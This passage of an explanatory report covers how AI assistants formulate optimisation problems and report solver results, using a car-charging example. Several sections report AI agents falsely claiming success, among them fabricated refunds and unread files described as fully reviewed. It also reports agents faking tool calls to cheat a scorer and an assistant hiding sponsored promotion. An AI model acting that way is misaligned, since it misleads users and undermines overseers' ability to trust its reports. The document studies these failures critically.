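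*ORPilot* proposes a classifier to distinguish a wrong formulation from an impossible request, based on the solver's status, the structure of the constraints and features of the user's description. The minimal conflict could help. If it contains a budget of 7 pence and the user typed £7, the formulation is wrong. If every constraint in it matches something the user said or a known fact about the charger, the request is probably impossible.

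Both mistakes harm the user. If the assistant treats a faulty formulation as an impossible request, the owner gives up a charge that £7 would have paid for. If it makes the opposite mistake, the owner may get one of the plans in the table. When the evidence is unclear, the assistant can ask the user about the conflict: "I have your limit as 7p. Is that right?"

An assistant can also use the user's priorities to decide which requirements to relax. In *AWARE-US* (2026), when a search returns nothing, the language model infers from the conversation which requirements matter least to the user before it loosens any. This should lead to better suggestions than an arbitrary choice, but the inference can be wrong, so the assistant still needs to tell the user what has changed.

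### Why the solver should decide

A language model could also assess whether a request is possible, without using a solver. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, tested this on two problems that are hard even for computers. Minor-embedding means fitting a network of variables onto a quantum chip whose parts have few connections. Three-colouring means giving each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. This is like assigning events to three time slots when some events can't share a slot.

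The researchers trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 labelled examples of each problem. In the results below, it answered each question eight times. If any of the eight answers gave a valid solution, the researchers took that as the model's final answer. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict.

| Problem and model | Possible cases judged correctly | Impossible cases judged correctly | Overall |
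|---|---|---|---|
| Minor-embedding, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| Minor-embedding, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Minor-embedding, trained small model | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Three-colouring, GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | 99.8% | 50.4% |
| Three-colouring, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.3% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Three-colouring, trained small model | 95.8% | 81.9% | 89.2% |

GPT-5.2 called too many problems impossible. About half of the test problems were in fact impossible, so the results understate how damaging this error would be in everyday use. If nine out of ten requests were possible and the model had the same error rates as on minor-embedding, nearly four in five of its "impossible" verdicts would be wrong. Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 made the opposite mistake in the home-energy study by scheduling cars that could not charge in time, so there is no single bias that a developer could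 correct for.

The trained model did much better, but mainly on the kind of problem it was trained on. On minor-embedding problems outside the range of its training data, it identified only 75.6% of the impossible cases. In the main test, it identified every solvable minor-embedding case but gave a valid solution for only 23.4% of them. An assistant built on such a model could correctly tell a user that a request is possible and then present a plan that doesn't work.

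A program can quickly check a proposed plan against every constraint, so a mistaken "yes" is easy to catch. A mistaken "no" is harder to catch because there is no plan to check, and the user may give up. The assistant therefore needs a proof before it calls a request impossible, and neither language model supplied one. Wang and colleagues relied on exact optimisation and mathematical tests to label the impossible examples in their training data.

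The case for using a solver is weaker when the problem is too hard for it. Given 60 seconds per problem, Gurobi proved impossibility in only 17.2% of the impossible minor-embedding cases and found a solution for 54.6% of the possible ones. In the remaining cases it would time out, which an assistant can honestly report as "I haven't found a plan yet". A trained model's guess could help decide whether to search for longer. The researchers also used the model's flawed solutions as starting points for a search program, with some success.

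Household requests are usually much easier. In the home-energy study, a free solver took less than a second to solve each day's problem. It could have detected all the impossible requests for which Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 invented schedules.

However, the solver can check only the constraints it receives. The trip-repair tests by Yuan and colleagues showed that it can miss a conflict when a language model extracts those constraints wrongly.

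### False claims of success in other work

Researchers have studied false claims more widely in agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses "false success" to mean that an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise. He examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation. In one example, an agent tells a customer that an airline has refunded $686 when the database shows no refund.

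| Setting | False success as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 48% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% |
| AppWorld, everyday apps | 75.8% |

These figures are shares of failed runs. Of all tau2-bench runs, about 6% ended in a false claim of success. The share of failed runs that did so ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded whether it thought it had succeeded. It excludes two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished.

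In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated user could check the system's state independently. Advani suggests that this may have reduced false claims, but cautions that there was only one such setting. If he is right, false claims may be more common when assistants report an optimiser's results, because users usually cannot check what they are told.

Confident wording also misleads language models that act as judges. Advani asked five of them whether agents had completed their tasks, and even the best did only modestly better than guessing. The judges tended to accept a run as complete if it ended with words like "successfully", whatever had happened. A simple program trained on word patterns found 72% of the false successes when it could flag 10% of the runs for human review, although half of its flags were false alarms. With the same limit, the best judge found 13%.

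Newer models also overstate what they have done when the task is possible but tedious. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of those runs, the agent claimed a full review in 52.8%, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

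Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

An assistant that relays a solver's result has an easier job than these agents because it receives a short, explicit status. A customer-service agent may have to work out from many earlier steps that a refund never went through. The file reviews were also deliberately demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably lead to overclaiming. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an assistant would tell a user that an infeasible request had succeeded. None of these studies gave a model a solver's result and counted how often the model's reply contradicted it.

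The comparison is closer for assistants that do more than relay one result. A language model that schedules appliances itself has to detect its own failures, just as these agents do. An assistant that uses a solver can still overstate how much it has checked. If the car's owner asks for every way to make the charge affordable, the assistant might run the solver once with a larger budget and once with a smaller charge, then reply that these are the only options. It would have reported both runs correctly but missed the option of the extra cheap hour.

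### Fabrication, omission and intent

These false reports can come about in several ways, although studies sometimes call them deception. An assistant fabricates when it states a result that no tool returned. It omits when it leaves out something it should have disclosed, such as a requirement it dropped. It deceives only if it has the correct information and misreports it to mislead the user. The reply "Your car will be full by morning for £4.90" is a fabrication whether the assistant never ran the solver, misread the result or deliberately hid it.

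Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that an agent completed a task as required when the record does not show that it did. They describe this as a mismatch rather than "evidence of intentional deception", and they count a disclosed substitute as faithful. By that standard, an assistant may offer the car's owner 35.3 kWh for £5 as long as it says that a full charge was not possible.

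The file-review study compares each report with the agent's own record, so it also requires no judgement about intent. It shows that models can mislead users in quite different ways.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

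Counting both false statements and omissions, Grok-4.6 misled the user in about 76% of its incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look much more honest than Claude Opus 5. An optimisation assistant could likewise mislead a user by falsely saying "I found a plan that meets all your requirements", or by describing the plan without mentioning the missing charge.

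The home-energy results show fabrication, and the everyday tasks studied by Song and colleagues show broken requirements and undisclosed changes. Neither set of results establishes an intention to deceive, and some details suggest ordinary mistakes. For example, Claude and Gemini stated the correct deadline alongside a schedule that missed it, which would be unlikely if they were trying to hide the error. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without checks that it had. That looks more like a failure to check than a lie, although a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what led to its answer.

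Training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward convincing summaries and can't see the work behind them, a model may learn to say it has finished a task whether or not it has. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's report that its older model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI reported that it reduced the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

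It is less clear whether that training carries over to other situations. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete, but those reviews were possible to finish. When requirements conflicted in the everyday tasks, GPT models were among those that usually explained the problem. A model may learn to admit that a request is impossible and still overstate how much work it has done.

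Smyth and colleagues cite stronger evidence of intent from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, into agents that hacked a company's infrastructure while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Jonah and colleagues report nothing comparable in the home-energy runs, where the models had no such scorer to fool.

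## How should costs, trade-offs and the word "best" be reported?

When a request is possible, the assistant gives the user a plan and often calls it the cheapest or the best. This implies that none of the plans the user doesn't see is cheaper or better. If the car's owner drops the £5 limit, the claim is justified because the solver has proved that no full charge costs less than £6.40.

The proof covers one objective and one set of constraints. It supports the statement "£6.40 is the lowest price for 40 kWh on tonight's tariff", but not "This is the best plan for you", because the solver compared only bills. An owner who wants the car ready by 3 am, or who worries about wearing out the battery, might prefer a more expensive plan, but the solver would take that preference into account only if the formulation included it.

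### When the solver stops early

Suppose a florist asks for the cheapest delivery round, and the solver runs out of time. The best round it has found costs £68, and it has proved that no round can cost less than £64, which is called the bound. The £4 difference between the two is the optimality gap. The florist's round may cost up to £4 more than the cheapest possible round, or it may already be the cheapest.

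Solvers usually give the gap as a percentage, here about 6%. A florist who hears "a 6% gap" could easily conclude that the round is 6% too expensive. "This round costs £68, and no round can cost less than £64" is clearer, and it helps the florist decide whether to wait. A longer search might find a cheaper round, or it might only prove that £68 is the lowest possible cost.

Bounds often come from an easier version of the problem, in which whole-number choices can take fractional values. The easier version allows every real plan and some impossible ones, so its lowest cost can't be higher than the real problem's.

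A plan can be the best possible without anyone having proved it. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solvers for 81 planning problems of moderate size. The instructions allowed a program to label its plan "optimal" only if it had a proof, and there was no penalty for the label "feasible". One problem was to cut an order from as few pieces of stock as possible. Claude Sonnet 5's program used 87 pieces, which was the true minimum, and labelled the plan optimal. But it had considered only the cutting patterns it generated itself, and Gurobi's "optimal" status referred to that smaller problem. To prove the claim, the program needed a lower bound that held for all patterns. A bound of 86.4 pieces, for example, would have been enough, because the number of pieces must be whole. After feedback, the model's second program also used 87 pieces, but it checked that number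 against such a bound before labelling the plan optimal.

Claims without proof appeared in 96 of 1,429 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of them. No other model made more than two, so most current models can follow the rule. The count depends on the judgements of GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, and the researchers did not check the programs it accepted.

A test that only compares plans with the known optimum would have passed the 87-piece answer. An assistant can easily make the same mistake in conversation. If it has compared three electricity tariffs, it can call one "the cheapest of the three" but not "the cheapest tariff".

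### Plans made without a solver

When a language model writes the plan itself, it gives no proven bound on how far the plan is from the optimum. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems written in ordinary language, and checked each plan against every constraint and against an optimum that Gurobi had proved. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints in 65.0% of cases. In 30.5% of all cases, it met them and also came within 0.1% of the optimum.

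Some kinds of problem were much harder to optimise than to satisfy.

| Problem | Plans that met every constraint | Of those, within 0.1% of the optimum | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 83.3% | 68% | 0.03% |
| Staff shifts | 70.8% | 60% | 0.00% |
| Order of jobs on machines | 76.7% | 45% | 1.32% |
| Delivery routes | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Where to open depots | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |

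In the depot problems, GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint on all 20 tasks, but every model's plans cost at least 0.80% more than the lowest cost. The models seem to have opened cheap depots and assigned nearby customers to them, which is sensible but misses savings that depend on the whole network. A manager could check such a plan line by line and find nothing wrong. A gap of 9.41% would add about 60p a night to the car's £6.40.

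The models also misstated the costs of their own plans on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro assigned everything correctly but gave a cost 2.3 times the true one.

In the newer *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems from established collections. GPT-5.5 did best, with a valid schedule in 55.9% of cases, and the runner-up's rate was 29.5%. On one set of 200 hard project-scheduling problems, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 4.0%. Constraint order doesn't affect an exact solver's proven optimum, but the researchers found that describing the same problem differently, particularly by reordering the constraints, could change how many constraints a model broke.

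*Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking found the optimum for 77.0% of 400 problems about ordering jobs on machines, and came within 5% of it for 90.2%. By contrast, GPT-5.4 at its default settings produced no valid schedule for this kind of problem in *SCHEDBench*. The tests used different problems, so we can't attribute the difference to the extra reasoning alone.

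How close a model's plans come to the best possible also depends on the structure of the problem. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to rearrange towers of blocks in as few steps as possible. When each tower held only one needed block, the model found shortest plans with more than 100 such blocks, while a conventional planning program struggled beyond about 25. When each tower held two, the model's valid plans took about 25% to 35% more steps than necessary. A user who had seen the model do well on the first kind of problem would have had no reason to expect these longer plans on the second.

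Language models also do worse on larger problems. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) had two models divide power among radio channels. On small problems, the answers were often close to the best possible. Given a single attempt, Gemini 3 Flash Preview found no optimal answer with 190 channels or more, and on large problems both models tended to return the wrong number of values. Guo and Bereyhi recommend checking the results with conventional software.

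Models do better when they write a program to solve the problem. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), programs by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.1% of the best existing method on all 971 cases of one revenue problem. But a good method doesn't automatically give a bound on the best possible value. Without that bound, an assistant can tell the user what a plan costs and, once a program has checked it, that it meets the requirements, but it can't say that no cheaper plan exists.

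### What one more unit is worth

Users often want to know what would make a plan cheaper. For problems like the car's, the solver returns part of the answer along with the plan, as shadow prices. A shadow price is the change in the best objective value per unit change in a constraint's limit.

In the £6.40 plan, the last 12 kWh cost 30p each. One more kilowatt-hour of cheap capacity would replace a kilowatt-hour at 30p with one at 10p, so the shadow price of cheap capacity is 20p per kWh. An extra cheap hour would add 7 kWh of that capacity and save £1.40.

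Two extra hours would save £2.40, not the £2.80 a reader might expect, because after 12 kWh there is no expensive electricity left to replace.

| Extra cheap hours | Lowest cost | Actual saving | Saving predicted by the shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £6.40 | – | – |
| 1 | £5.00 | £1.40 | £1.40 |
| 2 | £4.00 | £2.40 | £2.80 |
| 3 | £4.00 | £2.40 | £4.20 |

The 20p price holds until cheap capacity reaches 40 kWh, and then it drops to zero. The charging requirement also has a shadow price, which is 30p per kWh between 28 and 70 kWh. Below 28, each kilowatt-hour costs 10p, and above 70 the charger can't deliver the energy. The limit on expensive hours has a shadow price of zero because the plan doesn't use them all.

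In linear problems, using a shadow price beyond its range always overstates the saving from a looser limit and understates the cost of a tighter one. An owner who cuts the charge from 40 kWh to 20 kWh would save £6.00 according to the shadow price, but really saves £4.40. An assistant that multiplies the shadow price by the whole change will therefore tend to promise too much.

In the examples Chen and colleagues print, OptiChat's replies about profit leave out the range over which the shadow price holds. Gurobi's Explainer gives this range with each shadow price, so an assistant built on similar output could write "about 20p for each extra kilowatt-hour, up to 12 more".

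Solvers can also calculate how far an unused option is from being worthwhile. Suppose the owner could use a public charger at 45p per kWh. The best plan doesn't use it, and the charger's reduced cost is 15p, because its price would have to fall to 30p to match the most expensive electricity in the plan. "It would need to be 15p cheaper" is a short, exact answer to "Why not use the public charger?"

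### Choices that come in whole units

Most timetables, routes and rosters have no shadow prices that an assistant can use in this way, because their costs change in jumps that no single price per unit can describe. Suppose the car's charger can run only for whole hours, at 7 kWh each. A need of 40 kWh then takes six hours and costs £7.00. Reducing the need to 36 kWh saves nothing, because charging still takes six hours, but reducing it to 35 kWh removes an hour and saves £2.10.

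The assistant therefore has to ask what change the user has in mind, put it into the formulation and solve again. OptiChat does this for models with whole-number choices, and declines to give shadow prices for them. Solving again takes longer than reading off a shadow price, but it also works for large changes, where a shadow price would fail even in a linear problem.

When neither run finishes, the difference between the two results may not be the difference between the two best values. Suppose the florist asks about using a different van, and the second run stops with a £66 round and a bound of £63. The new round is £2 cheaper than the old one, and the florist can act on that. It doesn't show that the new van itself saves £2, because the best round costs between £64 and £68 with the old van and between £63 and £66 with the new one. Switching might save as much as £5 or add as much as £2.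 The £2 difference might simply mean that the second search came closer to its best round.

### More than one goal

The car's owner may care about both the bill and the charge. With a flexible charging target, the solver could offer 28 kWh for £2.80, 35 kWh for £4.90 or 40 kWh for £6.40. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. A plan that delivered 35 kWh for £5.60 would not be Pareto-optimal, since the owner could have the same charge for 70p less. An assistant can safely discard that plan, but it can't say which of the other three is best without knowing how the owner weighs cost against charge. Choosing how to repair an impossible request involves the same kind of trade-off.

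A common method gives each goal a weight and adds up the weighted scores. In effect, the weights set a price on a kilowatt-hour of charge. If that price is between 10p and 30p, the solver returns 28 kWh. Above 30p, it returns the full 40. At exactly 30p, every amount from 28 to 40 is equally good, so no weights make 35 kWh the single best answer. Yet an owner with a 33 kWh journey tomorrow would probably want about that much, because charge beyond what the journey needs is worth much less to them.

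Weights can also rule out a compromise completely. Two friends share a lift to different events, and there are three possible routes.

| Route | First friend is late by | Second friend is late by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| C | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |

Routes A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. Suppose an assistant scores each route by multiplying each friend's delay by a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1, and chooses the route with the lowest total. Route B always scores 6. The scores of A and C always add up to 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or less, and no weights select B, although many pairs of friends would choose it. An assistant that can only change the weights might tell the friends that one of them has to be ten minutes late.

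A cap avoids the problem, because if neither friend may be more than seven minutes late, B is the only route left. A reference point, which is a target for each goal, also works. With a target of five minutes each, B misses by at most one minute and the other routes miss by five, so a solver that minimises the largest miss chooses B. The school-timetabling assistant that Drossman and colleagues tested can cap a goal as well as change its weight, so it can reach compromises of this kind.

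### ParetoChat

Few people would ask for a reference point by name. *ParetoChat*, by Ceyhan (2026) of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, describes an assistant that chooses among these methods for the user. A language model turns each request into weights, a target, an order of priority or limits on the goals. A solver then finds a plan, and the assistant presents it and explains how it interpreted the request.

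In an example with two goals, cost and average delivery time, the conversation went as follows.

| The user asked for | The language model set | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| A balance of both goals | Equal weights | €9,000, 36 minutes |
| A time of around 30 minutes | A target | €25,000, 34 minutes |
| Something in between | Equal weights, within the range of the first two plans | €14,000, 35 minutes |

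The second reply was misleading. ParetoChat told the user that it had looked for a delivery time "as close as possible to your target of 30 minutes", although a plan with a time of exactly 30 minutes existed, for €100,000. Ceyhan explains that the system avoided this extreme because the user had earlier wanted a balance, which is reasonable. But the user could not have known that 30 minutes was possible, or what it would cost.

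No study with human participants has tested ParetoChat. In Ceyhan's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user. It could have each plan scored against a set of preferences that it did not know in advance. The problems involved two to four goals, and Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods in which users set targets or state which goals should improve and which may get worse. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

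ParetoChat showed the simulated user about five to seven plans on average, compared with nine to 25 for the other methods. With simple preferences, where each unit of a goal was always worth the same, its final choices were often about as good as theirs. When improvements mattered less as a goal neared its best value, ParetoChat's choices were the worst on average for every kind of problem. Longer conversations helped. On three-goal problems with simple preferences, it found the best plan in one of 30 runs at first, and in nine of 30 when the simulated user was told to continue for at least 15 rounds. A real person might give up long before that, especially as each conversation took several minutes of computing.

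A more basic problem appeared in a demonstration on past orders, when the user asked ParetoChat to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers with the lowest delivery delay. The system gave that goal a weight of 0.8 and returned a plan with 288 minutes of total delay. When the user asked what the minimum was, it returned the same plan. A third attempt used a weight of 0.9 and reached 285 minutes. The system did as asked only when the user named the "lexicographic method", which puts one goal strictly before the others. The resulting plan had the same 285 minutes of delay and was worse than the previous one on another goal.

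The user had asked about one goal, but the answer was a compromise between three. ParetoChat shows its settings so that users can correct such mistakes, but a lay user is unlikely to know the term needed to correct this one. Even 285 minutes may not have been the minimum, because the company's software doesn't guarantee the best assignment. It would have been accurate to say "The lowest I've found is 285 minutes".

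### How the options steer the choice

Ceyhan's three-goal test problems had about 4,900 Pareto-optimal plans on average, and the simulated user saw six or seven of them. Any assistant has to select which plans to show, and its selection influences what the user chooses. Ceyhan cites earlier research in which people's final choice could depend on where they started and which alternatives they saw along the way.

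*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can make up a shortlist on the spot, without anyone having decided what belongs on it. People can inspect a shop's shelves or a search engine's rankings, but there is no comparable record of what a model might have offered. An assistant with a solver can at least choose its shortlist from calculated plans, but its selection affects which plan looks moderate. If the car's owner sees 28, 35 and 40 kWh, 35 looks like the moderate choice. If the owner sees 35, 40 and 50 kWh, 40 does, and it costs £1.50 more.

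The order of options has a clearer effect on language models than on people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of closely matched products significantly influenced 13 of 17 models, and they usually preferred the one they saw second. The paper describes order effects in people as typically modest and dependent on the situation. The models are now old, but if an assistant lets a language model pick three plans from a solver's longer list, the order of that list could decide which plans the user sees.

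Wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 529 participants in total. The explanations all contained the same verified fact about a product's sustainability. The fact had no detectable effect on choices when stated plainly. When the explanation described its good consequences or mentioned that other people choose such products, the odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled, which would raise a 50% share to about 67%. Participants were just as satisfied with their choices and found the explanations just as clear, so asking users whether they are happy with an assistant would not reveal this influence.

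If 40 kWh would fill the car's battery, "35 kWh for £4.90" and "5 kWh short of a full battery, for £4.90" describe the same plan, but the second may push the owner towards the full charge. Giving the same two figures, charge and cost, for every plan avoids favouring one by describing its benefit and another's loss. The choice of which plans to show can still influence the owner, so the assistant should also say that other amounts are available.

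### Whose objective

Companies can use the same influence for their own benefit. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an assistant based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, close to the fifth expected by chance. When the assistant promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. When the assistant had instructions to hide its intentions, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

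No optimiser was involved, and choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision. But a company can also put its own interests into a solver's objective, where they are even harder to see. Suppose an energy supplier runs the car's assistant and earns 2p on each cheap kilowatt-hour and 8p on each expensive one. If the solver maximises the supplier's earnings from a 40 kWh charge, it schedules the whole charge in the expensive hours, and the owner pays £12.00 instead of £6.40. The plan meets every constraint, and the solver has proved it optimal. An assistant that calls it "the optimal plan" reports the solver's status correctly, but the owner will naturally take the phrase to mean the lowest bill.

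The conflict is usually less obvious. A supplier may combine the customer's bill with the strain on its network. Just Eat Takeaway's three goals for assigning orders are pickup delay, delivery delay and travel time to pickups. They don't include earnings or finishing near home, which a courier may care about. ParetoChat's "balanced" plan balances only the goals the company has entered, and Ceyhan notes that the system doesn't systematically detect other goals.

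An assistant should therefore name the objective whenever it calls a plan the best. If the objective includes the deployer's interests, running the solver again with only the user's goals shows how much those interests cost the user. In the supplier's case, the assistant could say "This plan costs you £5.60 more than the cheapest one", which gives the owner a reason to ask for the other plan in a way that a general notice about the company's interests does not. Salvi and colleagues tested a label, so their result doesn't settle whether a figure like this would protect users better.

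## Can a report match the solver and still mislead the user?

Suppose the car's owner asks for a full charge tonight "for about £5". The assistant enters £5 as a hard limit, the solver proves that no plan can meet it, and the assistant replies that a full charge for £5 isn't possible. The proof is correct and the reply matches it. But the reply can still mislead an owner who needs the car tomorrow and would happily have paid £6.40, because "about £5" wasn't meant as a hard limit.

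The assistant can give a more useful answer if the budget is a soft constraint, with a penalty for each penny overspent. The full charge is still a hard constraint, so the solver returns the £6.40 plan whatever the penalty, and the assistant doesn't need to know how much the owner dislikes overspending. It can reply, "A full charge costs £6.40, which is £1.40 more than you mentioned. Is that all right?"

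The opposite mistake, treating a real limit as a preference, can be worse. Suppose an owner has a prepayment meter with £5 of credit. If the assistant lets the solver exceed the £5, the solver returns the same £6.40 plan, and the credit runs out during the night.

*OptArgus* includes both mistakes in its catalogue of modelling errors. In its example of a preference turned into a rule, a factory wants to fill its orders first and then balance the work across its production lines as far as possible. Requiring exactly equal workloads may rule out every plan. The solver would then return the same status as for a contradictory request, so *ORPilot* proposes distinguishing the two kinds of infeasibility.

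Often the user's wording is the only clue to how strict a requirement is. In the benchmark *ASTOR* (2026), language models have to judge this from modal words, such as "must" or "should", or from explicit comparisons. They also have to decide whether the solver should satisfy softer requirements in strict order of priority or weigh them against each other.

Sometimes even experts can't tell whether a requirement is hard or soft. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, found a problem that forbids landing before a target time but also sets a penalty for doing so. Apart from such cases, confusion between hard and soft requirements looks rare in their data, accounting for one of the 1,638 errors that their checking tool classified in formulations from eight systems, and four of 200 from GPT-5.6 Sol. But benchmark problems tend to state their limits more precisely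 than people who say "about £5".

### Right value, wrong formulation

Researchers usually test formulations by solving them and comparing the objective value with a known answer. *OptArgus* measured how many errors this check misses. Thirteen language models each formulated 484 problems, and optimisation experts inspected all 6,292 formulations. About 12% of those that gave the right value contained an error, with the share ranging from 1.0% to 31.1% across models.

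| Model | Right value | Fully correct | Errors among right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| SIRL, a small specialist model | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| ORLM, a small specialist model | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

SIRL gave the right value more often than any other model, but Kimi K2.5 wrote far more correct formulations, so a developer who compared only values would wrongly choose SIRL.

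These figures provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they expected these models to make too few mistakes on such easy problems, though both can still fail on harder ones.

Wu and colleagues inspected 359 formulations by DeepSeek V4 Flash that had given the right value, and found errors in only four, or 1.1%.

| Error in the formulation | Why the value was still right |
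|---|---|
| Left out a minimum of five large boxes | The best plan uses six anyway |
| Required at least ten orders (100 chairs) from a supplier instead of ten chairs | The best plan buys nothing from that supplier |
| Gave network links the same capacity in both directions | The best route avoids the links this changed |
| Reversed shortage and surplus in a stock calculation | A plan exists with no penalties at all |

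The two results are hard to compare, even though several researchers worked on both studies. *OptArgus* covers 13 models, some of them very small, while the later figure comes from one newer model. The problems also differ, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got the right value on only 44.8% of the later set, so this inspection missed many of the harder ones. The closest comparison is with the older DeepSeek V3.2, at 5.1%. The drop to 1.1% could reflect a better model, different problems or different judgements about which errors matter.

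In all four cases, the mistake did not change the best value. The same could happen with the car. If the assistant leaves out the 42 kWh limit on the expensive hours, the cheapest full charge still costs £6.40, because that charge needs only 12 kWh from those hours. But if the owner later asks for 75 kWh for a bigger car, the solver returns a plan costing £16.90, although the charger can supply only 70 kWh in a night.

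A matching value shows only that a formulation gives the right answer for one set of numbers. An assistant in everyday use lacks even that evidence, because nobody knows the right value in advance.

Asking a language model to reread its own work doesn't help much. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check and repair its formulations, it fixed 7.9% of those that gave wrong values but broke 6.6% of those that gave right ones. Their method, OPT-Kraken, extracts the requirements and data from the request, checks the formulation against both, and allows only edits that the request supports. With the same model, it fixed 29.9% and broke none, but about a third of the final formulations still gave the wrong value.

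Automatic checkers also raise false alarms. The checker in *OptArgus* reported errors in about 15% of correct formulations, compared with 52% for a single language model doing the same job. An assistant that asked the user about every alarm would ask many pointless questions.

### Details that change on the way to the solver

The home-energy interface built by Michelon and colleagues shows how small errors get into a formulation. Its optimiser needs eight values: the householder's city, number of electric cars, arrival and departure times, lowest and highest comfortable temperatures, and the first and last dates to plan for. The language model collects them one at a time. It works out what to ask, asks the user, and passes the answer to a tool that stores it in a fixed format. The optimiser runs when all eight values are stored.

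Another language model played the householders, giving short, direct answers in the easy test and adding irrelevant details in the hard one. The best of three small Mistral models stored 96.9% of the values correctly in the easy test, 78.8% in the hard one, and 88% on average across three levels of difficulty. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 88% would mean that all eight values were right in about 36% of conversations. The true share may be higher, because the errors were concentrated in temperatures and dates. The scoring was also strict enough to count "OXFORD" as wrong if the expected answer was "Oxford".

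When asked for a maximum temperature, a simulated user might reply "between 18 and 19 degrees Celsius", and the model might store 18.5 instead of 19. The storing tool would accept 18.5 because it checks only the format of a value. The optimiser saves money by heating the house to the maximum temperature while electricity is cheap, so the lower figure could raise the bill slightly. The schedule would still be optimal for the stored values, and the householder would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

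Other assumptions never come up in the conversation. The formulation always requires a full car battery by the departure time, and none of the eight questions lets a householder say that half a charge would do. *LAPPI* (2025), which presents an assistant with a similarly fixed formulation, gives the example of a traveller who wants an early lunch. Even this small change needs a time constraint that the designer may not have included. Asking for missing numbers, as Sadeghi and colleagues do, can't solve this problem, because their method assumes the structure of the formulation is already right.

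### When "best" means closest to a draft

The optimiser in Google's trip planner has the unusual objective of finding a workable itinerary similar to one a language model has drafted. As Zhai and Awasthi explain in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (2025), the draft lists activities, how long each should take and how important each is to the user's request. The system then looks up opening hours and travel times, and searches for substitute activities.

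The program optimises the itinerary in two stages. First, it finds the best one-day timetable for each small group of activities and scores it, mainly on whether it is feasible and how closely it matches the draft. Then, starting from the drafted itinerary, it swaps activities between days as long as this raises the total score.

The draft can capture preferences that are hard to write as constraints. When a user asked for lesser-known New York museums without large crowds, the full system suggested only lesser-known ones. Without the draft, the itinerary also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim.

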